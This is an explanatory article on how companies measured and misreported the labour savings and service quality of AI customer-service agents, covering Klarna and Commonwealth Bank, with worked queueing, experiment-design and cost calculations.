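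Klarna's reversal was only partial. Customers could already ask for a person in 2024, when Siemiatkowski told CBS News that this option was important, and the AI agent's share of the work grew after the announcement. According to CX Dive (2025), Siemiatkowski said in November 2025 that the agent was doing the work of more than 853 full-time workers and had saved the company $60 million. It is unclear whether that is a yearly saving or the total since the launch. By May 2026 the agent was handling 80 percent of support chats with no reduction in satisfaction scores, according to WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook* (2026), which draws on Klarna's annual report for 2025.

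Workers' share of the chats therefore fell from a third to a fifth. Klarna reversed only its approach to the remaining human service. It had treated that service mainly as an expense, and it now began to recruit for it and promote it. The company has not said how many people it recruited through the pilot, and there is no sign that the 700 jobs done by the AI agent went back to people.

The Star's headline for its report on Klarna's stock market listing, *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), describes what happened fairly well. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) is more misleading. It lists Klarna among companies rehiring workers because AI fell short of expectations. Klarna did recruit, but its AI agent was handling a larger share of chats than when it launched.

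### Layoffs, departures and outsourced jobs

Many accounts of Klarna also combine three separate reductions in jobs.

| | Who employed the workers | Size of the reduction | Connection with the AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs in 2022 | Klarna | About 800 | None, as they came before it and included no support workers |
| Departures without replacement, mainly since late 2023 | Klarna | From 4,352 employees at the end of 2023 to about 2,800 at the end of 2025 | Klarna credits its use of AI across the company |
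| Less outsourced support | Outside suppliers | About 700 full-time jobs in early 2024 | Direct |

Siemiatkowski said the layoffs followed a change in investors' mood, and he complained to CBS News that people had wrongly linked them to the AI agent. Klarna stopped recruiting in October 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left. Fortune (2024) also attributes most of the reduction by late 2024 to attrition. Siemiatkowski told the magazine that he had won employees' support by promising them part of the savings as faster pay rises.

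Klarna's prospectus, as reported by Banking Dive, lists 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024. The company attributed the decline to deliberately reducing headcount and to using AI, but the first drop, of 1,175 people, came before the AI agent launched. In February 2026, Klarna said its headcount had fallen by 49 percent since 2022, which leaves about 2,800 people.

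None of these totals include the outsourced support workers. Klarna's headcount would be the same whether a supplier dismissed 700 people because Klarna no longer needed them or moved them to another client, and no public figures show which happened. Klarna could therefore truthfully say that it had laid off no support workers, though people who answered its customers may have lost their jobs.

Journalists have often missed these distinctions. The Irish Examiner ran the headline *Swedish 'buy now pay later' firm Klarna says AI chatbots led to layoffs*, although the company was shrinking mostly through departures. CX Dive's November article also says that Klarna laid off workers when it introduced the AI agent. Readers who combine such reports with news of Klarna's 2025 recruitment might wrongly conclude that it fired 700 employees and then hired them back.

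### Klarna's support costs since the launch

The company's accounts show what it spends on customer service and operations, though they do not separate support from the other operations.

| Period | Customer service and operations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million |
| 2023 | $240 million |
| 2024 | $203 million |
| First half of 2025 | $102 million |
| First half of 2026 | $112 million |

Fintech Takes points out that spending fell by $47 million in the year before the AI agent launched and by only $37 million in the year after, and suggests that generative AI contributed less than Klarna implied. The comparison is a reason for caution, but it does not measure the AI agent's effect, because spending might have risen in 2024 without the agent as the business grew. The AI tool that workers used before the launch may also have contributed to the earlier fall. The drop from $0.32 to $0.19 per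 transaction does not isolate the agent's effect either, because it is measured from early 2023 and includes a year of savings from before the launch.

Klarna's spending on service and operations has since started to rise. Klarna (2025) reported $53 million for the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) report $58 million for April to June, up 14 percent from $51 million a year earlier. Over the same year, the value of purchases through Klarna rose 18 percent and active customers rose 8 percent. Spending therefore fell from $1.64 to $1.58 per $1,000 of purchases, but rose from 46 to 48 cents per customer.

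The large savings seem to have ended, and costs now grow roughly in line with the business. Better human service may explain part of the increase, but so may more customers, higher spending on other operations and exchange-rate changes. The 2026 results include neither a satisfaction score nor the AI agent's share of chats, so they don't show whether customers are getting better service for the extra money.

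### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot, an AI system that talks to callers, on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the voice bot had reduced calls to workers by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) reports that a spokesman defended the investment as a way to automate simple queries and help customers faster.

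Members of the Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and had told team leaders to answer the phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union calls the bank's claim "an outright lie" and accuses the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

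In August, the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its initial assessment had been an error and the 45 jobs were not redundant. It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which cites the *Australian Financial Review*. Chief executive Matt Comyn said the bank had apologised, and the workers could keep their jobs, move to other positions or leave with a payment. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

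The union had an interest in portraying the cuts as unjustified, but its account of overtime and team leaders fits what a short-staffed contact centre would be expected to do. The bank's concession is stronger evidence because it was embarrassing to make, but it does not establish that the bank lied or that the voice bot failed. Neither side published weekly call volumes.

The bank's figure could have been correct even while calls were rising. Suppose customers made 50,000 calls a week before the voice bot arrived and 54,000 afterwards, and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them. Workers would then receive 52,000 calls, which is 2,000 fewer than without the bot but 2,000 more than before. Whether the bank can manage with fewer workers depends on how many calls they receive compared with before, not just on how many the bot handles.

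The bank also did not say whether the 2,000 calls included people who hung up on the bot without an answer.

Two thousand calls a week are too few to account for 45 full-time jobs unless the calls were very long. If each call takes six minutes, they add up to 200 hours of work, enough to occupy about seven workers who each spend 30 hours a week on calls. To occupy 45 workers, the calls would have to average about 40 minutes, which is implausible for simple queries. The bank may have expected the voice bot to take many more calls later, or had other reasons for some of the cuts, but it did not publish a calculation.

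The bank reversed 45 of the 90 job cuts but did not announce that it would withdraw the voice bot. In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the Finance Sector Union warned that the bank might still replace other workers with machines. Two prominent cases are weak evidence of how often companies undo such cuts, and surveys of many employers are a better guide.

### How a wrong forecast produces a long queue

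A contact centre that expects 15 percent fewer calls might cut its staff by 15 percent. If calls do not fall, customers can wait several times longer, because queues grow much faster than each worker's workload when workers are busy nearly all the time.

Erlang C, a formula that contact centres have long used to plan their staffing, shows how large the effect can be. It starts from the amount of work arriving:

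a = calls per hour × average call length in hours.

If a centre receives 100 six-minute calls an hour, a is 100 × 0.1, or 10. The calls bring ten hours of work every hour, so at least ten workers would be busy on average. With exactly ten, the centre could never catch up after a busy spell. With N workers, where N is greater than a, the chance that a caller has to wait is

P = W ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + W), where W = (aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − a).

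The terms before W in the brackets represent the situations in which at least one worker is free, and W represents those in which everyone is busy. The average wait across all callers, including those who get through at once, is

average wait = P × average call length ÷ (N − a).

The bottom of the fraction, N − a, is the spare capacity. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

Suppose a call centre has 13 workers and receives 100 calls an hour. Managers introduce a voice bot and cut the staff to 11, expecting workers to receive only 85 calls an hour. The table shows the average waits in seconds.

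| Calls per hour | With 13 workers | With 11 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 9 | 47 |
| 90 | 14 | 77 |
| 95 | 22 | 132 |
| 100 | 34 | 246 |
| 105 | 53 | 600 |

If the forecast is right, the average wait goes from 34 to 47 seconds, which most callers would hardly notice. The wait rises even though calls and staff both fall by 15 percent, because a smaller group copes less well when several people call at once. If calls stay at 100 an hour, the wait is 246 seconds, about seven times as long as before the cut, and at 105 calls an hour it reaches ten minutes.

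With 18 percent more calls than the forecast 85, spare capacity has fallen from 2.5 workers to one, which alone makes the wait 2.5 times as long. The chance of having to wait has also roughly doubled, from 33 to 68 percent. Together, these changes make the average wait five times as long as managers expected.

Overestimating the number of calls shortens waits by much less than underestimating it lengthens them. With 11 workers, 15 fewer calls an hour than the forecast 85 would cut the average wait from 47 seconds to 11, while 15 more would add 199 seconds. A forecast that is right on average can therefore still produce long waits on average, so a manager who is unsure of the forecast should keep more workers than the most likely number of calls requires.

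Managers can also predict the number of calls correctly but underestimate how long the remaining ones will take. If the 15 calls that the voice bot takes each hour are simple ones that would have lasted three minutes each, the other 85 average about six and a half minutes. The average wait with 11 workers is then 109 seconds, more than twice what managers would have predicted from the number of calls alone.

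The formula assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, that their lengths vary widely, and that nobody hangs up. Real callers do hang up, which keeps queues shorter than the largest figures in the table. But those callers get no help, and some will call again, adding to the next hour's calls.

Commonwealth Bank's contact centres are much larger than this example. A large centre needs proportionately less spare capacity, because busy and quiet moments tend to even out across many callers. With 850 calls an hour, a single group of 89 workers would keep the average wait at about 51 seconds, while ten separate groups of 11 would need 110 workers to do about as well. But with less spare capacity, the large centre is less able to absorb extra calls. If 1,000 calls an hour arrived instead, the 89 workers could finish at most 890 of them, and the queue would grow every hour until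 enough callers hung up.

Such a cut is also hard to undo quickly. At the software firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, new workers without an AI assistant took eight to ten months to reach a good speed. Some of the people Commonwealth Bank planned to dismiss had worked there for decades, according to the union. If the bank had let them go and then hired replacements, calls would probably have taken longer for months, and longer calls lengthen queues just as extra calls do.

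Existing staff can help much sooner. In the example with 11 workers and 100 calls an hour, one more person on the phones cuts the average wait from 246 to 81 seconds, and a second brings it back to 34 seconds. Managers who have cut too many jobs therefore have good reason to offer overtime and send team leaders to answer calls, as Commonwealth Bank's workers said their managers were doing.

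## Testing speed and customer-rated quality together

Neither Klarna nor Commonwealth Bank published a comparison of how AI affected both its labour needs and its service. A company can make this comparison by running a randomised test that measures both on the same contacts. The test needs careful design, because average ratings and handle times change as soon as AI takes some of the work, even if workers do nothing differently.

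### Averages that change when workers do not

Suppose workers handle 1,000 contacts a week. Of these, 600 are easy, take 6 minutes each and get an average rating of 4.4. The other 400 are hard, take 15 minutes each and average 3.4. An AI agent then takes over 500 of the easy contacts and gets an average rating of 4.1. For simplicity, assume that every customer leaves a rating and that the AI agent handles its contacts without help from a worker.

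| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts handled by workers | 600 easy, 400 hard | 100 easy, 400 hard |
| Workers' minutes per contact | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| Workers' mean rating | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| AI agent's mean rating | none | 4.1 |
| Mean rating from all customers | 4.0 | 3.85 |
| Hours of work | 160 | 110 |

Each worker serves each kind of customer exactly as before, but most of their remaining contacts are hard. The workers therefore seem to have become 38 percent slower and less popular. Their average rating is now (100 × 4.4 + 400 × 3.4) ÷ 500 = 3.6, half a point below the AI agent's.

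Customers rate the AI agent lower than the workers on the same easy contacts, 4.1 compared with 4.4. This 0.3-point loss affects half of all customers, so it accounts for the whole 0.15-point drop in the overall rating.

The automation rate is also misleading, because the AI agent takes half the contacts but saves only 3,000 of the 9,600 minutes of labour, or 31 percent. Workers' own contacts per hour fall from 6.25 to 4.5, while contacts per hour of paid work across the whole operation rise 45 percent, from 6.25 to 9.1.

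A company can correct the workers' figures by calculating them separately for easy and hard contacts, then weighting them by the original case mix. This gives 0.6 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 3.4 = 4.0, the same as before. The company has to label each contact before the AI agent or a worker handles it, because otherwise it may label an easy contact as hard after the AI agent handles it badly.

Even among contacts labeled easy, an AI agent tends to finish the easiest ones, so labels never fully capture how hard the remaining contacts are. In a telemarketing experiment described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, an AI chatbot spoke to customers first and filtered out those who were not interested. Less skilled sales workers then took longer, because the customers who reached them were harder to deal with.

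With randomisation, the company doesn't need perfect labels. It compares everyone who started under the new arrangement with everyone who started under the old one, regardless of who finished the contact. In the example, that comparison is 3.85 against 4.0.

### Randomising customers, workers or teams

To test an AI agent that serves customers on its own, a company should usually assign customers at random to either the agent or a worker. Each customer has to stay in the same group throughout. Otherwise, someone who gets the AI agent on Monday may get a worker when the problem returns on Wednesday, and the company cannot tell which of them affected the outcome. *Selling in the Wild* calculated each visitor's group from a scrambled version of their identifier, so returning visitors saw the same version of the website.

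The weakness of this design is that both groups of customers share the same workers. If the AI agent frees workers' time, queues become shorter for everyone, including the comparison group, and the test misses the improvement. If it creates repeat contacts, both groups wait longer and the test misses some of the harm. A pilot on 1 percent of customers barely changes the queue, so it provides little evidence of how many workers a full launch would need.

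Randomising customers works badly for assistance and supervised automation. A worker who learns something from a suggested reply can use it with customers in the comparison group. Supervising an AI agent can also change how workers treat other customers, as it seems to have done at Alibaba, where ratings rose on chats that did not involve the AI agent. If Alibaba had randomised chats within each worker's queue, that improvement would have raised the comparison group's ratings and made the AI agent look worse.

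Randomising workers, as Alibaba did, is better for these arrangements. The company then has to keep sending both groups the same kinds of customers. Taobao's routing algorithm uses workers' past performance, according to Ni and colleagues. Alibaba kept the algorithm unchanged during its test of the assistant, but in a longer test, the algorithm might start sending different customers to workers whose ratings improved. A company can prevent this by freezing the performance scores that the routing uses.

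Randomising teams makes sense when the new arrangement involves managers, training or a shared queue, but most companies have too few teams to do it reliably. Fouarge and colleagues studied a company in which two of five teams received AI-guided training. There are only ten ways to choose two teams from five, so a random draw would give the training to the two best-performing teams one time in ten. If a company drew ten teams from 20, the chance of picking the ten best would be one in 184,756.

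A company that plans to give every worker a tool can randomise when each one gets it. It should then check that the dates were random. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* tested whether workers' characteristics predicted when they got the tool. If experienced workers had tended to get it early, the comparison would have been suspect.

Testing the assignment system before switching on any AI is also worthwhile. *Selling in the Wild* ran this test on 100 websites, and two failed. During the trial itself, a consent banner recorded some events twice on two sites, which made the number of visitors in each group wrong.

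### What to decide before the test starts

The main measure of output should be the number of problems that stay solved per hour of paid work, including time spent watching the AI agent. For quality, the company needs the mean rating, the share of ratings that are one or two, and the repeat contact rate, both overall and for the types of contact that the AI will handle.

The company should also write down the smallest gain in output worth having, the largest loss of quality it will accept, and how it will group the data. These choices can decide the result. In Wang and colleagues' study, the rise in repeat contacts on the AI agent's chats was statistically significant when they grouped the data by hour but not when they grouped it by day.

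*Selling in the Wild* lists in advance the results that would count as failure. For example, a gain in sales would not count if the return rate rose by more than half a percentage point. Tannenbaum's later switch from a 10 percent margin to 7 percent shows why it helps to file such a plan with someone outside the company.

The plan should also set the end date in advance. If a company checks for a significant difference ten times and stops as soon as it finds one, it will find one in about 19 percent of tests in which the AI has no effect, instead of the intended 5 percent. The company still has to watch for serious harm during the test. *Selling in the Wild* did not examine the main results until the end but checked for harm every week, using statistical tests that allow for repeated checking. The AI was paused on two sites because of unauthorised discount offers.

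Both groups of customers should get the same survey, at the same point and equally often. *Frequent rating requests can change how customers experience a service* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes research by Stephanie Hong and Ed O'Brien with 16,311 participants. Repeated rating requests made people notice small changes more, so their enjoyment fell faster when an experience was getting worse. An AI agent that asks "Did that help?" after every answer may therefore irritate customers when a single question at the end would not.

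### How long to follow customers

The company has to keep counting repeat contacts after the last customer enters the test. Two days is often too short, as the shrinking gap in T-Tech's test showed. *Selling in the Wild* counted refunds and cancellations for 30 days after its trial ended, and a refund desk should do something similar.

The test also has to last long enough for people to get used to the change. Workers at Alibaba were still increasing their use of the assistant after four weeks, and callers to the telecommunications company needed time to learn how to talk to its AI. A reasonable plan is to admit customers for eight weeks, follow each for 30 days, and estimate the effect separately for each week. The company could then see whether the result depends on the first two weeks.

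If it adopts the new arrangement, it should keep a small random group on the old one to measure longer-term effects.

### Customers who do not leave a rating

If 15 percent of customers rate their chats and their average rating is 4.0, the average for all customers could be anything from 1.45 to 4.85. The low figure assumes that everyone else would have given a one, and the high figure a five. This range is too wide to help anyone decide.

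Narrower bounds require an assumption. The economist David Lee's method, which *Selling in the Wild* planned to use for visitors who chose to chat, assumes that the new arrangement makes some people more willing to respond or some less willing, but not both. Suppose each group has 10,000 chats, and 1,500 customers leave ratings without the AI agent, averaging 3.90, while 1,650 leave ratings with it, averaging 3.86. If the AI agent prompted some customers to respond and discouraged none, 150 of those 1,650 would not otherwise have rated the chat.

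Nobody knows which 150 they are, so the method calculates the average for two extreme cases. Removing them lowers the average to 3.75 if they all gave fives and raises it to 4.15 if they all gave ones. The AI agent's effect on customers who would have responded either way is therefore between −0.15 and +0.25 points.

A difference of only 1.5 percentage points in response rates was enough to make a small loss indistinguishable from a moderate gain. The response rates would have to differ by less than 0.4 percentage points for the bounds to be within 0.1 points of each other. Even if the response rates were identical, a company would learn nothing about the 85 percent of customers in each group who don't respond.

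Reweighting can help a little. If new customers respond half as often as long-standing ones, the company can count each new customer's rating twice. This corrects for differences the company knows about, such as how long someone has been a customer, but not for how annoyed they were by the chat.

The best remedy for missing ratings is to contact a random sample of the customers who didn't respond and try hard to get an answer from each. If the sampled customers average 3.4 and the 15% who responded unprompted average 4.0, the overall average is 0.15 × 4.0 + 0.85 × 3.4 = 3.49. A few hundred such calls in each group would show whether the AI agent leaves more of the customers who didn't respond dissatisfied than workers do.

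Survey response bias may differ between human and AI support. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* reports that satisfied customers are more likely to answer surveys about human support, but finds no such pattern for chats that its AI agent handled alone. If this is right, survey ratings overstate satisfaction with human workers relative to AI. Fin sells both the AI agent and the scoring system it recommends instead of surveys, so a company should check whether the pattern holds among its own customers.

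### How many chats the test needs

Suppose a company wants to rule out a drop of 0.1 points in the mean rating. The number of rated chats it needs in each group is

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings and d is the largest acceptable loss. The 1.96 limits to 2.5 percent the chance of approving an arrangement whose true loss is as large as d. The 0.84 gives an arrangement that does no harm an 80 percent chance of passing. With a standard deviation of 1.6,

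n = 2 × 1.6² × 2.8² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 4,000.

If 15 percent of customers leave a rating, each group needs about 27,000 chats to collect roughly 4,000 ratings. With the standard deviation of 1.77 in Wang and colleagues' data, each group would need about 4,900 ratings. T-Tech's eight-day test had fewer than 1,800 ratings in each group.

The choice of margin matters much more. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 points quadruples the sample from 4,000 to 16,000 rated chats. The formula also assumes that the new arrangement does not lower ratings. If it lowers them by 0.03 points, which the company would accept, the test needs about 8,000 rated chats to show that the loss is below 0.1.

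Measuring repeat contacts requires no survey, so the test can use every chat. With a repeat contact rate of 40 percent, 27,000 chats in each group are enough to rule out a rise of about 1.2 percentage points.

These numbers apply when the company randomises customers. If it randomises workers, ratings of the same worker tend to resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information. The required number of ratings has to be multiplied by

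1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of ratings per worker and ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between workers. If each worker gets 40 ratings and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95. The company then needs about 11,900 ratings from about 300 workers in each group, or 79,000 chats.

Running the test longer does little to reduce the number of workers needed. With 80 ratings per worker instead of 40, each group still needs about 250 workers, and it would need at least 200 however long the test ran. Adjusting for each worker's pre-test ratings helps more, because it removes stable differences between workers.

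Wang and colleagues had 647 workers and 115,243 ratings, including those from before the test. That is about 14 times the total that the simple formula requires, but it was only just precise enough to test for a 0.1-point loss across all chats. For the chats eligible for the AI agent, they would have needed about ten times as much data.

### Three rules for deciding

Once the company has results for output and quality, it needs a rule for combining them. It can add the two together in a weighted index. It can also set a quality floor and accept any worthwhile gain in output, provided the test rules out too large a loss of quality. The strictest rule is to require a clear improvement in both.

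The next table applies these rules to three invented results. The floor is a loss of 0.1 points, and all gains in output are statistically significant. The index treats 0.1 points as worth 10 percent of output.

| | Output | Rating (plausible range) | Weighted index | Quality floor | Better on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent that takes easy contacts | +45% | −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.08) | +30, accept | Reject | Reject |
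| Tool that drafts replies | +15% | 0.00 (−0.07 to +0.07) | +15, accept | Accept | Reject |
| AI-guided training | +3% | +0.10 (+0.03 to +0.17) | +13, accept | Accept | Accept |

The index takes the size of each change into account, so a huge gain in output can make up for a trivial loss of quality, as it often should. But the score depends on the weights, so a manager who chooses them after seeing the results can justify almost any decision. If 0.1 points were worth 40 percent of output, for example, the AI agent's score would be 45 − 60 = −15 and the company would reject it.

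Requiring improvement on both measures avoids arguments over weights, but it rejects the drafting tool, which lets workers help 15 percent more customers with no sign of worse service. The rule suits a company that wants to advertise its service as both faster and better. It can first test whether quality is no worse and then, if the tool passes, test whether quality is better. *Selling in the Wild* notes that testing in this fixed order does not increase the risk of a false positive.

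A quality floor is usually the best basis for a decision, but it needs three safeguards. One is to apply it separately to the customers the AI will serve. In the case-mix example, the overall rating fell by 0.15 points, but the rating for customers moved to the AI agent fell by 0.3. If the AI agent had taken only 100 contacts, the overall rating would have fallen by 0.03 points and could have stayed above the floor, even though those 100 customers would have been served just as badly.

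The company should also compare every new version with the original service, not just with the previous version. Four updates that each lower customer ratings by 0.08 points could all pass, even though together they lower ratings by 0.32 points.

Each additional floor makes a harmless arrangement more likely to fail by chance. If it has an 80 percent probability of passing on ratings and, independently, an 80 percent probability of passing on repeat contacts, it passes both only 64 percent of the time. Raising each probability to 90 percent raises the combined probability to 81 percent, but requires about 5,400 rated chats in each group instead of 4,000.

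### Separate results for stronger and weaker workers

A tool can pass on average while making some workers worse. A company can check for this by dividing its workers into fifths, but each group then has only a fifth of the data, so its plausible range is more than twice as wide as the range for all workers. Ruling out a 0.1-point loss in every fifth takes about five times as many ratings as ruling it out on average. Most companies would do better to choose two or three groups in advance.

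To limit the effect of luck, the company should rank workers on one month's results and measure their baseline in a different month. It should then compare workers with and without the tool within each performance group. Routing can complicate comparisons between groups. Taobao's algorithm uses past performance to assign customers, so its top workers may get different customers from its weakest ones. A tool might then appear to suit weaker workers when it suits the problems they are given.

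Speed and quality can also improve for different workers. Fouarge and colleagues found that newer workers' calls shortened the most, because they kept customers on hold for less time, while long-serving workers improved more in how they spoke to customers. A company that measured only handle time would have concluded that its experienced workers gained little from the training.

Workers' experience of the change is also worth measuring. In the telemarketing experiment, higher-skilled workers reported more motivation after AI took over the routine part of the job, while lower-skilled workers reported stress and lower morale.

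### Using AI to grade every chat

An AI model can grade every conversation, including those that customers do not rate. This removes the problem of non-response, but the model's grades may be wrong.

Simple agreement with human graders can mislead when most chats get the same verdict, as with Nubank's address check. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

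Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The address check had 89 percent agreement, and the correct verdict was the same for 78 percent of chats. If the grader gave each verdict about as often as the analysts did, chance would produce 65 percent agreement, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or a little under 0.7.

Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share the same mistake. On another of Nubank's checks, Gupta and colleagues found a kappa of 0.95 between two OpenAI models after improving the grading instructions. Yet the model they used as the grader matched the analysts on only 82 percent of chats.

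A comparison between workers and AI depends most on whether the grader makes the same mistakes about both. Suppose workers and an AI agent each give wrong answers in 10 percent of chats. If the grader catches 80 percent of the workers' errors but only half of the AI agent's, because those are written more fluently, the measured error rates will be 8 percent for the workers and 5 percent for the AI agent, and the AI agent will look more reliable even though the two are equally reliable.

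Fin reports that its AI grader scores its AI agent higher than customers do, and attributes the difference to customers' bias against bots. Customers probably have some bias, but a grader that is too lenient towards AI would produce the same gap.

A company can check the AI's grades by having people grade a random sample of chats from each group without seeing those grades. Ideally, the graders also don't know which group a chat came from, as in Wang and colleagues' study, though they can often guess when AI wrote it.

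The company can then correct the AI's grades. Suppose the AI's grades average 4.3 for the AI agent and 4.1 for workers. On the sampled chats, people grade the AI agent 0.2 points lower than the AI does but grade workers the same. Both corrected averages are then 4.1. If the difference between human and AI grades typically varies by about one point from chat to chat, sampling 500 chats in each group leaves the corrected difference between the groups uncertain by about 0.12 points either way. Ruling out a 0.1-point loss would take about 1,600 graded chats in each group. That is less than half the number of customer ratings the test would otherwise need, and the company can choose the chats at random.

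### Showing workers their AI grades

A company that grades every conversation can show workers the results. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study*, reports on an experiment that Abdulhalim, Kim and colleagues ran at an American software company. Their model predicted a customer's rating from a call's transcript and features such as interruptions and speaking patterns. Workers in the comparison group got the company's usual coaching. The others could also look at a dashboard with daily feedback, which for some included their team's average.

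Giving workers access to the feedback had little effect overall. Those who chose to look at it improved, but less so if they could also see the team average. Workers who looked may have already been keener to improve, so making everyone look might not produce the same gain.

The outcome measure was also the model's own predicted rating. A worker who learned to interrupt less might score higher because customers were happier, or only because the model predicts higher ratings when workers interrupt less. Ratings from actual customers, or data on repeat contacts, would help show which explanation is right. Three of the researchers were current or former employees of the company.

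Feedback may work better when it comes through a person, as it did in the training that Fouarge and colleagues studied. An older field experiment, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, found that AI feedback made employees more productive because it was higher quality, but telling them it came from AI made them less productive. Hiding the source is a poor solution, since workers have good reason to want to know how their employer monitors them. A company could instead test whether the same feedback works better when a trainer explains it.

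If a company uses AI grades to measure the results of a test, it should tell both groups of workers about the grading. Otherwise, one group may behave differently only because it knows that software is checking every chat.

### When pay depends on one measure

Test results also depend on how workers are paid. Workers paid per chat may use an AI assistant to finish chats sooner, while those paid for high ratings may use it to write more careful replies. A company should keep pay rules the same in both groups, and test again if it later changes them.

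The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed pay for jobs with several tasks in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others if they compete for the same time and attention. Suppose the company can measure speed but not quality. The best bonus for each unit of speed is then

b = (B₁ − B₂ × c₁₂ ÷ c₂₂) ÷ [1 + r × s² × (c₁₁ − c₁₂² ÷ c₂₂)].

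B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of extra effort on speed and on quality. c₁₁ and c₂₂ describe how quickly each kind of effort becomes more tiring, and c₁₂ describes how much effort on one makes the other harder. r is the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, and s² is the amount of luck in the measure of speed.

Suppose B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12, c₁₁ and c₂₂ are both 1, and r × s² is 0.5. If speed and quality do not compete, c₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 10 ÷ 1.5, or 6.7. If they compete strongly, with c₁₂ at 0.8, the best bonus falls to 0.4 ÷ 1.18, or 0.34. The company values and measures speed equally well in both cases, but in the second it should pay almost nothing extra for speed because the bonus would reduce quality too much. If quality were worth slightly more, the best bonus would be zero or negative, and a fixed wage would be better than any reward for speed.

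Paying workers for high customer ratings instead only partly solves the problem, because customers cannot judge everything that matters. Fay and Kozehgaran (2025) warn in *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* that companies that rely too heavily on these ratings can overlook the quality that matters most to customers in the long run. A worker can earn a top rating by promising a refund the customer is not entitled to. Workers may also try to pass angry customers to colleagues, or ask only happy ones for a rating.

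AI grading could make it practical to reward accuracy as well, but workers would soon learn which phrases earn high grades. A company that bases bonuses on AI grades should therefore keep some measures out of the bonus, such as repeat contacts and human checks of a random sample. If the grades rise while these other measures stay flat, workers have probably just learned what raises their grades.

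Bonus targets also have to allow for case mix. In the example at the start, a worker who needed an average rating of 3.8 to earn a bonus would have qualified easily before the AI agent arrived but fallen short afterwards, even though they treated customers the same way. The company would be cutting that worker's pay for handling the hard contacts it had chosen not to automate.

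## Weighing labour savings against worse service

Before a company can use a quality floor to reject an AI agent, it has to decide how much harm from the agent it will accept. One way is to calculate how many customers would have to leave for the lost profit to cancel the savings on labour.

### The cost of an automated contact

If an AI agent tries to help each customer first, the average cost of a contact is

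a + e × k × w + r × w + d × m.

Here a is the cost of the AI agent's attempt, e is the escalation rate, and w is the cost of having a worker handle an average contact. An escalated contact takes k times as much worker time as an average one. The variable r is the rise in the share of customers who return with the same problem, assuming a worker then deals with them. The variable d is the rise in the share of contacts after which the customer leaves the company for good, and m is the future profit lost with each of those customers.

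Suppose a worker contact costs $6 and an AI attempt costs $1. Suppose also that 30 percent of customers who start with the AI agent escalate to a worker, and that their contacts take the worker 20 percent longer than usual. Leaving out repeat contacts and departures, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 1.2 × 6 = $3.16, a saving of $2.84.

Repeat contacts barely change this result. A rise of five percentage points in their rate costs 30 cents, and the rate would have to rise by 47 points to cancel the saving. Losing customers is far more expensive. If the company expects to earn another $300 from a customer, the saving disappears when an extra 0.95 percent of contacts ($2.84 ÷ $300) lead the customer to leave.

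The next table gives the extra departure rate at which the company breaks even, for customers of different value.

| Escalation rate | Saving before departures | Customer worth $50 | Customer worth $300 | Customer worth $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.28 | 8.6% | 1.43% | 0.43% |
| 30% | $2.84 | 5.7% | 0.95% | 0.28% |
| 50% | $1.40 | 2.8% | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| 65% | $0.32 | 0.6% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
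| 70% | −$0.04 | none | none | none |

About 65 percent of the chats that Alibaba's AI agent started in 2024 needed a worker, while T-Tech's newer agent passed 19 percent to workers. At these prices, Alibaba's agent would save very little and T-Tech's would save about $3.60 per contact.

Losing even a few customers can outweigh the labour savings. On the chats eligible for Alibaba's AI agent, ratings fell as much as if two in five customers had given one star less. If one in 40 of those customers left because of it, departures would rise by one percentage point, which is more than a company with customers worth $300 each and a 30 percent escalation rate could afford. But nobody has measured how many of Alibaba's customers left. The change in departures, d, can also be negative, because some customers stay with a company that answers them at midnight instead of making them queue in the morning.

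A company can measure departures without a survey. The more each customer is worth, the smaller the rise in departures the company has to rule out, and the more customers its test needs. If 5 percent of customers normally leave within three months of a contact, ruling out a rise of 0.95 percentage points takes about 8,300 customers in each group. For customers worth $1,000, the company has to rule out a rise of 0.28 points, which takes about 92,000 in each group.

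### Savings that exist only on paper

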